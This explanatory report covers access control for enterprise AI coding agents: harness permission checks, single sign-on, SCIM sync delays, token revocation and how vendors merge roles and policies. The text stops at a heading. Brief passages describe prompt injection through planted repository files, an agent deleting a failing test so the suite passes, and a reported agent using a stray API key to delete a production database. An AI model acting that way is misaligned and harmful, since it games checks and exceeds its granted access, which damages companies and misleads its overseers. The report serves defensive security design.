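# Role-based access control and single sign-on for AI coding agents in enterprises: permission models and their gaps

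## What a coding agent can reach, and the controls a company places on it

An AI coding agent carries out software tasks by reading and editing files, running commands and calling other services. Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), GitHub Copilot and Devin (Cognition) are among the best known. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug, and the agent works out the steps and performs them, sometimes dozens in a row.

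A company that gives coding agents to its staff has to decide who may use them, on which code, and with what permissions. Many of the controls for this, such as a company login, staff groups and roles attached to those groups, predate the agents and were designed for human employees. The agents' vendors have added policy files, which an administrator writes once for everybody, and rules for individual commands. How well these controls work together depends first on what an agent does and what it can access.

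### The agent cycle

An agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model is a language model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot open a file or start a program by itself. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that passes its requested actions to the computer and can refuse them. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. In Anthropic's usage, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model.

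The model receives the task and proposes an action, such as running the project's tests. The harness checks the proposal against its permission settings, then runs it on the computer, blocks it or requests the user's approval. If the action runs, the harness returns the output to the model as text. The model then proposes the next action. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes this cycle repeating until the task is complete.

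According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Nobody specifies that sequence in advance, because each step depends on what the previous one returned.

Checking a model's proposed action before executing it is a design choice, and some harnesses barely do it. In the July 2026 versions that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of roughly 100 lines, executes whatever the model proposes unless the user switches on a confirmation mode. Its other limits concern cost, time, the number of steps and malformed replies. Pi, an open-source agent, lets its built-in tools run unconditionally with the full permissions of the person who started it. The reason given in its documentation is that a partial barrier might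 be mistaken for a real one. Claude Code and Codex apply several layers of checks before execution. A company therefore cannot tell from the label "agent" whether a product checks actions before executing them.

### Where the agent runs

An agent on a developer's machine can reach most of what the developer can. As of November 2026, Anthropic lists the agent's access as including the project's files, the state of its version history, the terminal, and any connectors the user has set up. A connector links the agent to another service, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to models. The terminal gives the broadest access because the agent can use it to run any command the developer could. If the developer has signed in to a cloud provider's command-line tool, the agent's commands can ordinarily use that login. The agent also has the machine's network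 access, which on an office network may include internal systems that cannot be reached from the public internet. Project folders often contain passwords and keys, and Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose them.

Some of this reach depends on a setting. In Claude Code's Manual mode, as Anthropic described it in August 2026, the agent needs the user's approval to write outside the folder where it started or to use its file-reading tools there. In auto mode, where a second model screens actions in the user's place, those tools read outside the folder without a prompt. By November, Anthropic had made auto mode the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions in current versions. A sandbox can narrow the agent's reach again by using the operating system to limit the files and network that a command can access.

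Each Claude Code session in Anthropic's cloud gets a fresh virtual machine with a clone of the repository, but nothing that the developer has installed or configured only on a laptop. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, the session connects to GitHub, the service that hosts the code, through a proxy outside the virtual machine. The developer's real GitHub token (a long secret string that works like a password) never enters the virtual machine. The version-control program inside holds a weaker, scoped credential, which the proxy verifies and swaps for the real token. The proxy also refuses requests to GitHub's programming interface for repositories outside the session. It does not restrict which branches (parallel versions of the code) the agent can update, so a company that wants to limit this needs to set rules on GitHub itself.

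The network setting for these sessions is similarly limited. New environments can reach package registries and a list of approved domains, which the user can shorten or extend. But connector traffic travels through Anthropic's servers and GitHub traffic through the proxy, so neither is checked against the list. Even with network access off, the program still communicates with Anthropic's API, and Anthropic acknowledges that data may leave the machine this way.

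GitHub's equivalent, the Copilot cloud agent, is more restricted by default. It works in a temporary environment behind a firewall, and according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, each task is limited to one repository, one branch, one pull request (a proposed change that awaits review) and 59 minutes. GitHub says only people with write access to the repository can assign it work. However, administrators can tell Copilot to ignore certain files, and the cloud agent can still read and change them. GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* notes that agents in Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor, are configured separately, outside the page where a company manages its cloud agents.

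Agents that start on a repository event use the same kind of cloud machine, but no person starts each task. A developer writes the instruction once, picks the tools, and chooses a trigger. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* lists a schedule, a new issue (a bug report or request), a new pull request, and new commits on an existing one. GitHub added comments as a trigger in August, according to *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026). An automation can reach the same files and network as the cloud agent in that one repository. GitHub attributes everything an automation does to the developer who created it, though someone else may have written the text that triggers it. For this reason, automations ignore events from people without write access unless the company opts in, and the creator cannot approve the resulting pull request. Any user with write access can create an automation,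 but repository administrators cannot see it in a list and see only the sessions it starts.

Claude Code has a similar feature that watches a pull request and responds to failed checks and review comments. Its replies appear under the user's GitHub name, labeled as the agent's. Anthropic warns that comments in some repositories trigger other automation, such as infrastructure deployment, so the agent's replies may trigger it too.

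### The vocabulary of access control

Authentication establishes who someone is. Authorisation settles what that person may do. A correct password accomplishes the first and leaves the second entirely open.

In a large company, a central service called an identity provider authenticates staff when they log in and stores each person's group memberships. Single sign-on lets employees use this one login for many products instead of keeping a password for each. A role is a named set of permissions, and role-based access control gives people permissions by assigning them roles, either directly or through groups. Companies use roles because, according to Anthropic's course for administrators, an organisation may have tens of thousands of members, too many to configure one at a time.

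Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. The principle is hard to apply to a coding agent because the steps of the task become clear only as the agent works.

Prompt injection occurs when a language model treats text in material the agent reads as instructions. The user's request, the contents of files and the output of commands all reach the model as text in the same context, and the model has to infer which parts are instructions and which are data. Anthropic gives the example of unusual instructions in a README, the introductory file in most repositories, that influence the agent's actions. Anthropic trains its models to resist prompt injection but still recommends limits outside the model. If a malicious file tells the agent to send customer data to an outside server, a network block stops the transfer even if the model follows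 the instruction.

### Dana's request and its five checks

Suppose Dana is a contractor at a company that uses Claude Code. The company's identity provider lists Dana in the Contractors and Engineering groups. Dana opens a terminal on a company laptop, in a copy of a private GitHub repository, and asks the agent to fix a bug that makes the invoice page show the wrong due date.

The first control is login, which the company's identity team sets up by connecting the identity provider to the Claude account and deciding how staff must prove their identity. Login confirms only that the person at the keyboard is Dana.

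The next check is on Dana's role, which determines whether Dana may use Claude Code at all. According to Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans*, as it stood in November 2026, the organisation's Owners, and anyone to whom they have given control over identity and access, define roles and attach each one to groups. Permissions from several roles add up, so if the role on Contractors grants only chat and the role on Engineering grants Claude Code, Dana can use Claude Code. If an Owner had switched Claude Code off for the whole organisation, neither role could restore access.

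Then the program on Dana's laptop applies the managed policy, a set of settings that an administrator imposes. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* explains that owners can write the policy in a web console, and the program fetches it when Dana logs in. Alternatively, the IT department can place a file on each machine. The policy controls how the agent program must behave on the company's machines, whoever is using them, and might, for example, switch off auto mode. Anthropic ranks it above every other source of settings, including Dana's own, though in a few security-related cases a stricter value from a lower-ranked source still applies.

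The model then begins to propose actions, and the harness checks each one against the permission rules to decide whether it may run. A permission rule is an instruction to allow an action, ask the user first, or deny it. The administrator can write rules in the managed policy, the team can write them in a settings file stored in the repository, and Dana can write them in personal settings. For example, the harness might run the tests without asking but wait for Dana's approval before running a command that downloads something from the web.

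The last check happens outside the agent. When the agent sends its fix to GitHub, GitHub checks the credential that came with the request and determines whether that account may make that change in that repository. The repository's administrators set the rules through access lists and branch protections, which can require a review before a change reaches the main version of the code. GitHub applies these rules to the agent's push much as it would to one that Dana typed by hand. For steps that never leave the laptop, such as editing a source file, the last check is the file permissions of Dana's user account.

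### Features and actions

Login and role checks both happen before the model has proposed any action. That order is reasonable in conventional software, where programmers have fixed what each feature does, so permission to use a feature amounts to permission for a known list of actions. An agent has no such list. Anthropic notes that traditional programs follow predetermined paths, while Claude Code generates its actions from context and goals. The role editor has one switch for Claude Code and a handful of others for extras such as cloud sessions. That one switch covers any command the developer could run.

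Roles give finer control over connectors. According to Anthropic's documentation, an administrator can set each tool on each connector to always allow, needs approval, or blocked. These settings control which tools a person's agent may use but not what it does with them, so a role that permits posting to Slack permits disastrous messages as well as helpful ones.

A role determines which features a person may use, but the harm depends on which actions the agent chooses. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third among the ten most important areas of AI security. The ranking deserves some caution because, as the paper discloses, several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services or oversight tools for agents.

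Dana's bug shows how the same permissions can allow very different outcomes. The agent might correct the date calculation, or it might delete the test that exposes the error, so that every remaining test passes but the invoices are still wrong. It might also follow instructions planted in a repository file and copy a customer's details into the pull request description, where people with no right to see them can read them. Security engineers call the agent in this third case a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority has led to act for them. All three runs consist of reading files, editing files and sending a branch to GitHub, and Dana's login, role and repository rights are the same in each. A permission rule could have stopped the third run when the agent tried to open the customer file, if someone had already written a rule for that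 file.

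## Company login, group membership and the removal of access

The identity provider holds the company's record of Dana's account and groups. Claude, Devin and ChatGPT each keep a separate member list, with their own roles and sessions, and copy from that record at set times. Between updates, the copies may not match the record, and an agent may keep using access that the company has already decided to withdraw.

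### From login to role

When Dana first logs in to Claude Code, a browser window opens at the company's identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID. Dana enters a password and usually confirms the login on a phone. The identity provider then sends the product a signed message, either an assertion under the older SAML protocol or a token under OpenID Connect. The product checks the signature, which proves that the message came from the company's identity provider and has not been altered. It then finds the matching account and issues its own token, which Claude Code sends with later requests. The identity provider is not involved again until the next login.

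Devin's *IdP Group Integration* includes an example of what the identity provider sends. Shortened, it looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "12345",
  "email": "johndoe@example.com",
  "groups": ["Engineering", "Admins"],
  "iss": "idp.example.com",
  "aud": "your_app_client_id"
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field holds the identity provider's identifier for the person. "iss" identifies the issuer, and "aud" identifies the intended audience, so that a different product can reject the token. Each field is a claim, meaning a statement the identity provider vouches for. Devin determines access from the group claim. It reads the two group names and looks up what an administrator has attached to them.

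Devin's November 2026 guide to single sign-on says an administrator can give a group a role across the whole enterprise or in particular organisations within it. Devin matches groups by exact name, including capitalisation. If the identity team renames Engineering to Product Engineering, a Devin account that learns its groups at login treats it as a new group with no role, and the engineers lose their access when they next log in. Devin also ignores groups nested inside other groups. People soon report these mistakes because they lose access. But if an administrator gave Dana a role directly, Dana keeps it even after being removed from every group.

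In Claude, each member has one organisation role, such as User, Owner or Custom. Members on Custom, like Dana, get all their permissions from the custom roles attached to their groups. The company has to use SCIM, the standard for creating, updating and removing accounts and groups in another product, to send Dana's groups from the identity provider to Claude. Anthropic's *Set up JIT or SCIM provisioning* explains that without SCIM, Claude can still use the identity provider's groups at login to choose the organisation role, but an administrator has to add members to Claude's own groups by hand. If nobody does, Dana can log in but has no permissions.

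OpenAI's *Getting started with identity and provisioning in ChatGPT Enterprise* lists two conditions for entry: the workspace must have an account for the person, and the person must prove their identity. Neither condition covers what an agent does after the person logs in. The token in Devin's example also has no field for a repository, command or task.

### Creating and removing accounts

A product can create an account when a person first logs in, which vendors call just-in-time provisioning. The identity provider can instead send changes through SCIM as they occur, whether or not the person ever logs in. SCIM manages accounts, while other protocols handle login. Devin's *SCIM Setup* says a company can use SCIM without single sign-on but advises having both.

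The methods differ most when somebody leaves. The table is based on documentation that Anthropic and Devin published in late 2026 and on OpenAI's *SCIM Integration FAQ* from the same period.

| Product and method | When the account appears | When groups or roles change | When the identity team removes the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, first login | At first login | By hand, or at the next login if the company maps groups to roles | The person cannot log in, but stays a member until an administrator removes them |
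| Claude, SCIM | Before first login | Automatically, if the company maps groups to roles | Claude removes the member automatically |
| Devin, first login | At first login | At each login | The person stays a member until an administrator removes them |
| Devin, SCIM | Before first login | As changes happen | Membership ends at once |
| ChatGPT, automatic account creation | At first login | By hand | An administrator has to remove the person |
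| ChatGPT, SCIM | An invitation goes out after the sync | At the next sync | ChatGPT removes the person after the sync |

Devin's documentation describes manual removal as the biggest operational gap in login-based accounts, but it has not always been consistent about whether manual removal is needed. The page with the token example, as it stood in May 2026, stated that removing a user from the identity provider deactivates that user in Devin, while the November guide states that nothing happens until an administrator removes the person in Devin as well. A company can check how its own set-up behaves with a dummy account. OpenAI's training material includes such a test as a standard step, which consists of adding a test user, removing the user, and confirming that the product behaves as expected.

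OpenAI strongly advises against using automatic account creation together with SCIM, because automatic creation can let in people whom SCIM does not manage, and only SCIM-managed users lose access automatically. Yet according to OpenAI's *Onboarding employees with existing ChatGPT accounts*, automatic creation is on by default for the first eligible Enterprise workspace in a new tenant (the shared area where a company keeps its OpenAI identity settings). A company that connects SCIM without checking that default may have both running.

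Removing a person only in the product may not be permanent either. Under first-login provisioning, Claude adds them back the next time they log in through the identity provider. ChatGPT can add them back at a later sync if the application is still assigned to them. Suspending their account at the identity provider may not prevent this, since some identity providers leave the assignment in place. OpenAI recommends removing the assignment itself or the group membership that grants it.

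Claude exempts the Primary Owner, the most powerful account in an organisation, from SCIM synchronisation so that a faulty sync cannot lock everybody out. If the Primary Owner leaves the company, SCIM will not remove the account, and somebody has to transfer the role by hand.

### When synchronisation overrides an administrator

Once a company turns on SCIM with group mappings in Claude, the mapping sets each member's organisation role. An administrator can still change a role on the members page, but Anthropic's *Manage groups and group spend limits on Enterprise plans* warns that the next full sync reverts it to the mapped role and that the audit log does not record the reversion.

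This can widen a person's access as well as narrow it. For example, a contractor might belong only to the Contractors group, whose custom role grants only chat. An Owner sets the contractor to Custom by hand, and the restriction works. But the company's mapping assigns Contractors to the User role, so the next full sync makes the contractor a User again. Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* explains that Users receive the capabilities the organisation has switched on, regardless of custom roles. Claude Code has to be switched on for the organisation so that its engineers can use it, which means the contractor can now use it too, if their seat type includes it. The audit log will have no entry for the change.

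The remedy is to put the contractor in an identity provider group that maps to Custom. That shifts control over the coding agent to whoever edits company groups. This person may work in a different department and may not know that membership in a group called Contractors now determines who can run commands on source code.

A wrong mapping can also remove many people at once. When an administrator enables group mappings with SCIM, Claude removes every member who is not in a mapped group, except the Primary Owner. Before the removal, Anthropic shows a preview with the number of members affected, and a warning if they make up an unusually large share.

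### Other ways to sign in

Connecting single sign-on does not by itself disable older login methods. Devin leaves email, Google and GitHub login on until an administrator turns them off. This is a greater risk if the company also relies on removing members manually, because a former employee who is still on the member list and still controls the GitHub or Google account they used may be able to log in without going through the identity provider.

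In Claude, requiring single sign-on is a separate setting from connecting it. Anthropic's *Switching to a different identity provider (IdP)* describes a temporary gap that opens when a company deletes its old connection. Claude signs out everyone on the company's email domains, and they can then log in through an emailed link until the new connection is ready.

If Dana were a contractor with an outside firm's email address, ChatGPT would treat Dana as an external member, and a workspace owner could exempt Dana from the single sign-on requirement. According to OpenAI's *Managing members, workspace roles, and seats in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, the exemption remains if a member is temporarily deactivated, but removing the member from the workspace clears it.

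Automated jobs need credentials that work without a person present, and these can last far longer than a login. OpenAI's *Access tokens* describes tokens that let a script or scheduled job run Codex as the person who created the token. The creator chooses when the token expires. OpenAI suggests 7, 30, 60 or 90 days, but also offers "No expiration". Anyone who obtains the token can start runs as its creator. Administrators can restrict who creates tokens and limit how long they last, but a new limit doesn't apply to existing tokens.

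Codex checks an access token when a run starts, and a revoked or expired token cannot start a new one. OpenAI does not say on that page whether removing the token's creator from the workspace also prevents new runs. An administrator handling a departure should therefore revoke the person's tokens explicitly, using the administrator's list of tokens, which shows who created each one.

Claude Code accepts several credentials besides a company login. According to Anthropic's documentation, it gives first priority to credentials for a cloud provider that hosts the model and second priority to a token set in the computer's environment. A developer with a valid company login may therefore be running the agent on a different credential. Removing that developer from the Claude organisation would not cancel a cloud provider's credential. On Anthropic's separate developer platform, even the narrowest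 Claude Code role lets a user create API keys for the agent. A guide by Scripps AI Enablement describes a one-year login token for automated jobs.

An ordinary Codex login can also persist. OpenAI describes a setup for private build servers where a person logs in once, copies the stored login to the server, and lets Codex renew it when it goes stale. It recommends API keys for most such jobs and says to treat the stored login file like a password.

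Automation that can prove its own identity can use shorter-lived credentials. Under OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference*, a build system presents a signed token from a provider the company trusts, and OpenAI exchanges it for a Codex token that lasts between 60 seconds and an hour. OpenAI suggests starting with ten minutes. The job still acts as one existing user or service account (an account for a program), with that account's permissions. But a leaked Codex token stops working within an hour, whereas a leaked access token with no expiry works until somebody notices the leak and revokes it.

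### How long access outlasts a change

Suppose the identity team takes Dana out of the Engineering group at 9:00. Dana is now only in the Contractors group, whose role does not include Claude Code. The company uses Entra. According to Anthropic, Entra pushes SCIM changes every 40 minutes, so the change may not leave Entra until 9:40. It goes to WorkOS, a company that relays directory changes to Claude. Anthropic's *How SCIM sync works for Enterprise organizations* states that Claude polls WorkOS every minute, so Claude may not receive the change until 9:41. The update then waits in a queue, usually for minutes. Role changes in Claude can take up to another 15 minutes to apply, so Dana may keep access to Claude Code until 9:56 plus the time in the queue.

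About an hour is therefore a reasonable upper estimate of the total delay on an ordinary day. It may be too high, since Anthropic gives these delays separately and they may not all apply in full to one change. But Anthropic also says the queue can take several hours when traffic is heavy, and it then accounts for most of the total.

An administrator can start a sync by hand, but this rescans the whole directory at about one minute per 100 members, so it takes about ten minutes for an organisation of 1,000 and would take more than three hours for one of 20,000. The scan reads only the data WorkOS already holds, so it cannot pick up changes that Entra has not yet sent.

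The total delay is shorter for ChatGPT. OpenAI says most identity providers take 30 to 40 minutes to sync, and *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* says a role change can take up to 5 minutes to apply. The total is therefore at most 45 minutes, or about 5 with Okta, which syncs immediately. Administrators cannot force a sync.

With SCIM, Devin applies group changes as they arrive. Without it, a person keeps the old group's access until their next login. There is no fixed time limit, so someone whose session stays open for a week keeps that access all week.

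These figures cover the time until the product's own records are correct. Access may last longer if the product has already issued tokens. For example, when an administrator edits a Codex federation rule, the change applies only to new tokens, and existing ones can remain valid for up to an hour until they expire. Disabling the rule revokes existing tokens, so in an emergency an administrator should disable the rule first and correct it afterwards.

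### Stopping an agent that is already running

Blocking a user's next login does not stop work already in progress. If the identity team disables Dana's account, Dana cannot log in again, but this does not revoke the Anthropic token that Claude Code already holds on Dana's laptop.

Anthropic's *User management* describes a sign-out command that ends Dana's sessions in every browser and cancels the tokens that Claude Code and other applications hold for the organisation. Cancellation is almost always immediate and takes an hour at most. The harness on the laptop can then no longer reach the model through that login, so the agent proposes nothing more. But a command that the agent has already started can still finish, because it is an ordinary process on the laptop and does not need the token. The copied repository also stays on the disk.

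Cloud sessions, by contrast, continue after the sign-out. Work in progress may fail, but the session then obtains new credentials without Dana logging in. Dana's routines, which are saved tasks that run on a schedule or in response to GitHub events, also keep starting new sessions. An agent could therefore open another pull request in Dana's name while Dana is signed out on every device.

API keys also keep working after sign-out. An Admin API key, which can manage members, still works after its creator leaves the organisation. OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* describes comparable credentials that are separate from any personal login, namely administration keys and tokens for Codex service accounts.

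When somebody leaves, the identity team needs to disable the account before an administrator ends the existing sessions. Otherwise Dana, once signed out, can sign in again immediately. Disabling the account works only if the company requires single sign-on. A login already under way can still be completed up to five minutes after the sign-out, so Anthropic advises checking and sending the command again if necessary. Keys, automation tokens, cloud sessions and scheduled routines each have to be dealt with separately.

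In Devin, existing sessions remain active until they expire, even after SCIM has removed the person's membership. Other software vendors have closed this gap. *SCIM provisioning*, by Nylas, which sells email and calendar interfaces to developers, states that deactivating a user ends their dashboard sessions within seconds. A dashboard is a simpler case than an agent with a half-finished job and its own virtual machine, but the comparison suggests that the delay comes from how a product handles sessions, not from SCIM.

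There is little evidence on how companies manage this in practice, and the largest recent survey comes from Delinea (2026), which sells identity security software and so has an interest in the results. It surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations with at least 500 staff that use AI. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% of the IT and security leaders said their organisation had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. Some organisations could revoke credentials immediately but needed more time to end the agent's session. Anthropic's and Devin's documentation shows the same split between revoking credentials and ending a session.

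Late detection was even more common. Delinea found that 55% of organisations took a full day or longer to notice that an AI tool or agent had gone outside its intended scope, and Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* reports that 19% noticed at once. These figures are self-reported and cover AI tools of every kind, not coding agents in particular. Delinea also recommends authorising access at the moment of action, which its product does. The 42% figure is probably more reliable, because an IT leader can know whether automatic removal exists, whereas the time to detection can be known only for incidents that somebody eventually found.

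If the detection figures are even roughly right, faster synchronisation would help mainly with planned departures and changes of team. The company knows in advance when that access should end, so cutting the synchronisation delay from an hour to a minute removes most of the time that access stays open too long. When an agent misbehaves, the delay starts only after somebody notices, often a day late. Clubic reports that in April 2026 a coding agent working in a test environment at a company called PocketOS found an unrelated API key and used it to delete the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

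## How several roles combine into one set of permissions

Claude combines the permissions from all of Dana's roles. The role assigned to the Contractors group grants only chat, but the role assigned to the Engineering group grants chat and Claude Code, so Dana has both. Some vendors combine roles differently, so the same two groups can give Dana full access in one product and none in another.

### The standard model of roles

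In its *RBAC Library* reading list, NIST, the US standards institute, names a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn as the original paper on role-based access control because it introduced a formal model. In that model, people receive permissions only through roles. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) developed the idea into a family of models with a simple core and optional additions.

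The core of role-based access control consists of users, roles and permissions, connected by two lists. The user assignment list pairs users with roles, and the permission assignment list pairs roles with permissions. A user can hold many roles, and many users can hold the same role. Sandhu and colleagues explain that a group is typically a set of users, whereas a role joins a set of users to a set of permissions.

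The model also has sessions. A session is a period of work in which a user activates some or all of their roles. It provides the union of the permissions in those roles, meaning every permission that at least one active role contains:

```
permissions(s) = ⋃ permissions(r)   over every role r in active(s)
active(s) ⊆ roles(u),   where u is the user who opened session s
```

With both roles active, Dana would have {chat} ∪ {chat, Claude Code}, which is {chat, Claude Code}. With only the contractor role active, Dana would have {chat}. Because the formula takes the union of the roles' permissions, activating another role can add permissions or leave them unchanged, but it can't remove any.

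Larger models in the family add hierarchies and constraints. In a hierarchy, a senior role includes all the permissions of the roles below it, so a lead engineer has an engineer's permissions. The best-known constraint is separation of duty, which prevents one person from combining two sensitive permissions. Its static form stops anyone from holding two conflicting roles, such as one that submits payments and one that approves them. Its dynamic form lets a person hold both roles but not activate them in the same session.

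Sessions would suit coding agents. Dana could start the agent with only the roles needed to fix the invoice bug, so if it followed instructions planted in a file, it would have fewer permissions to misuse. But the role documentation for Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and Devin from the second half of 2026 describes no way to activate only some of a person's roles, so all of them apply all the time.

A few personal settings let users restrict their own access. A Claude member can turn off a feature that a role has granted. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, people with personal or small self-serve business accounts can put strict limits on ChatGPT's web access and lift them for a single chat. Neither setting lets Dana start an agent with only the Contractors role. An agent that Dana starts for one small fix runs with all the permissions that Contractors and Engineering grant together.

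### Additive roles under a ceiling

Claude uses the union formula for custom roles. In Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, a feature passes through four levels. Anthropic can force it on or off under the company's contract, and an Owner can switch it off for the whole organisation. One of the member's roles then has to grant it, and the member can still turn it off personally. Leaving the contract and Dana's own settings aside, the rule is:

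```
features(Dana) = organisation's features ∩ (Contractors' features ∪ Engineering's features)
```

No role can grant access to a feature that the organisation has switched off. On older plans with two kinds of seat, the seat also limits access, so a member on a chat-only seat cannot use Claude Code, whatever their roles grant.

Additive roles are practical because the order of the groups doesn't matter and joining a group never takes a permission away. Anthropic recommends giving everybody a basic role and adding small roles for particular teams. The drawback is that excess permissions stay hidden, because a contractor who has one too many has no reason to complain, as a developer who lacked one would the same day.

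A user's combined permissions can also grow without anyone editing a role. If an administrator gives a Claude role "all capabilities", the role gains each new feature at launch, including betas and research previews. When a broad group has that role, every member gets the feature as soon as it is available to the organisation, even those whose other roles are narrow. A role with individually selected features does not gain new ones automatically.

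ChatGPT also adds up ordinary roles, but each permission in a role has one of three states. In OpenAI's December 2026 documentation, On grants the permission, Off withholds it, and Default copies the workspace's setting. A member has the permission if any of their roles is set to On, or to Default while the workspace's setting is on. Roles can differ from the workspace's setting, but they can't exceed the limits of the plan and seat type.

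Devin's rule is less clear. Its enterprise accounts contain organisations, each with its own members and resources. According to Devin's August 2026 documentation, a user can have one role in each organisation and one account-level role, which applies in every organisation the user belongs to. According to another page of the documentation, the roles a person receives directly and through groups add up, with no order of precedence. The two pages agree if the one-role limit covers only direct assignments, but this is not stated on either page.

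In either case, a Devin organisation-level role applies only within its organisation. Dana could be a member of the organisation that holds the invoicing code without belonging to the one that holds payroll. More roles in the invoicing organisation would not give Dana access to payroll, so separate organisations provide a boundary that a union of roles inside one organisation cannot.

According to Devin's July 2026 guide, a person at a US federal customer can use any model on at least one of their groups' lists of permitted models, provided the model is available to the team. An empty list has no effect. If none of the person's groups has a list, the person can use every model available to the team.

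Joining one restricted group therefore narrows Dana's choice of models, but joining a second can widen it again. If Contractors lists model A and Engineering lists A, B and C, Dana can use all three. Removing Dana from both groups would widen the choice further, to every model the team has.

### Why a "contractors may not" role removes nothing

Suppose an administrator creates a Claude role called "Contractors may not use Claude Code", leaves its Claude Code switch off and attaches it to Contractors. Dana's features are still {chat} ∪ {chat, Claude Code}, because an off switch means only that this one role does not grant the feature.

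In ChatGPT, setting a permission to Off in an ordinary role doesn't prohibit it, because another role set to On overrides the Off. A role set to Default can also override it if the permission is on for the workspace. Suppose Dana's contractor role turns web search off, and the company later adds Dana to a group that is testing a new model. That group's role leaves web search at Default. If the workspace has web search on, Dana can now search the web because of a role that has nothing to do with searching.

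The remedy in Anthropic's course for administrators is to create a separate group and role for people who need tighter limits, and to leave those people out of the group with wider access. In the course's example, a company called Pluto has an Engineering group with wide connector access. Its payments engineers need less, so Pluto puts them in a separate payments group and leaves them out of the Engineering group.

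The company could move Dana from Engineering to a new Contract Engineers group. But Dana may also get mailing lists or access to other systems through the Engineering group in the identity provider, and would lose those too. The administrator can instead detach the Claude role from Engineering and attach it to a new group that contains only permanent staff. Claude accepts groups from the identity provider and groups an administrator makes by hand, and a company can use both at once.

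This separation lasts until somebody adds Dana to another group. Claude has a "View effective role" screen that lists each of a member's permissions and the role that grants it, so an administrator can check the result after a change. To keep the roles separate, the company needs what the standard model calls a separation-of-duty constraint, which would prevent anyone from belonging to both groups. The vendors' role documentation doesn't describe such a constraint, so the company has to check the identity provider for members who are in both groups.

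If a member's groups have different spending limits, Anthropic lets administrators choose whether the higher or lower limit applies, but it has no equivalent setting for features.

### Connector levels in Claude

For connector tools, such as creating a ticket in the task tracker Jira, Claude's roles have levels instead of an on-off switch. Blocked hides the tool from the model. Needs approval makes the member confirm every call, and always allow lets the member choose to skip the confirmation. The organisation's own policy uses the same levels and acts as the ceiling:

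```
Dana's limit = stricter of:
                 the organisation's policy
                 the most permissive grant among Dana's roles
```

Suppose Dana has both the Contractors role, which blocks ticket creation, and the Engineering role, which always allows it. The organisation's policy is "needs approval". The more permissive of the two role settings is "always allow", but the organisation's policy is stricter, so it applies. Dana's agent can create tickets, but Dana must confirm each one.

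If the organisation changes its policy to always allow and leaves both roles unchanged, the result becomes always allow, and Dana can let the agent create tickets without asking. The block in the contractor role has no effect under either policy.

In Claude Code, the agent can call a connector's tool without a prompt only if the managed policy and the connector settings both allow it. Anthropic enforces connector levels on its own servers, and Claude denies access if the permissions fail to load. These levels don't apply to connectors that a member runs locally.

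A new role's default settings can undo a block set by another role. According to Anthropic in August 2026, a new role starts with every connector set to "needs approval". Suppose Dana is only in the Contractors group, whose role blocks Jira, and an administrator adds a Reporting role so that Dana can see usage statistics. If the administrator leaves the new role's connector settings unchanged, Dana can use Jira with approval, unless the organisation's policy blocks it.

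When another role grants a connector at a different level, Claude displays a warning with that role's name beside the connector. An administrator who sees the warning while creating the Reporting role can block Jira in that role too. To keep a connector from Dana, an administrator has to block it in every role Dana holds.

### Merging policies and choosing one policy

Grok Build, a code editor with a built-in agent, was called Cursor until SpaceX renamed it on 30 November 2026, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported. It introduced groups in June, and Cursor's *Changelog* gave the rule that the most permissive setting wins. Cursor's *Organization Groups* set out the details in August. These rules cover more than Claude's rules for features, because the groups can also carry settings for how the agent runs commands.

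Cursor merges these settings one field at a time. It combines the lists of commands that the agent may run automatically, so a command on any of the lists is allowed. The loosest sandbox setting applies, so the sandbox stays on only if every active policy that applies to the person enables it. File-deletion protection and browser protection, by contrast, stay on if any active policy enables them.

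Merging two policies field by field can produce one looser than either original. Suppose the Contractors policy turns the sandbox off but lets the agent run only the test command automatically, while the Engineering policy keeps the sandbox on but lets the agent run forty commands automatically. The Contractors administrator relied on the short command list, and the Engineering administrator relied on the sandbox. After the merge, Dana's agent can automatically run all the listed commands without a sandbox, which neither administrator approved.

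Cursor's *Model and Integration Management* advises setting the strictest defaults on the team and using groups only to widen access. This works if contractors have their own team, but a company with contractors and employees on one team has to set the defaults for the contractors and give employees more access through a group that contains no contractors. The same page describes a different rule for MCP servers, the programs that offer connector tools to the agent. For these servers, the list from the highest-priority source replaces the others.

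When a user matches several groups, Codex applies only the first matching group's policy, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration* as of June 2026. It ignores later matches, even for settings that the first policy leaves out.

OpenAI illustrates this with two policies, each assigned to a group. The first limits the sandbox to read-only and leaves approvals unset, and the later one restricts how the agent asks for approval. Someone in both groups gets the read-only sandbox but not the approval restriction, although policy from another source, such as a file on the machine, can still supply it.

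The advantage of first match is that Dana always gets a group policy that somebody wrote as a whole, but the order of the groups matters. Dana gets the contractor policy if Contractors is listed first and the engineering policy if Engineering is. An administrator who rearranges the list can therefore loosen Dana's limits without changing either policy or Dana's group memberships. Groups with stricter policies should go near the top, and each group's policy has to repeat every limit its members need.

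### When the stricter setting wins

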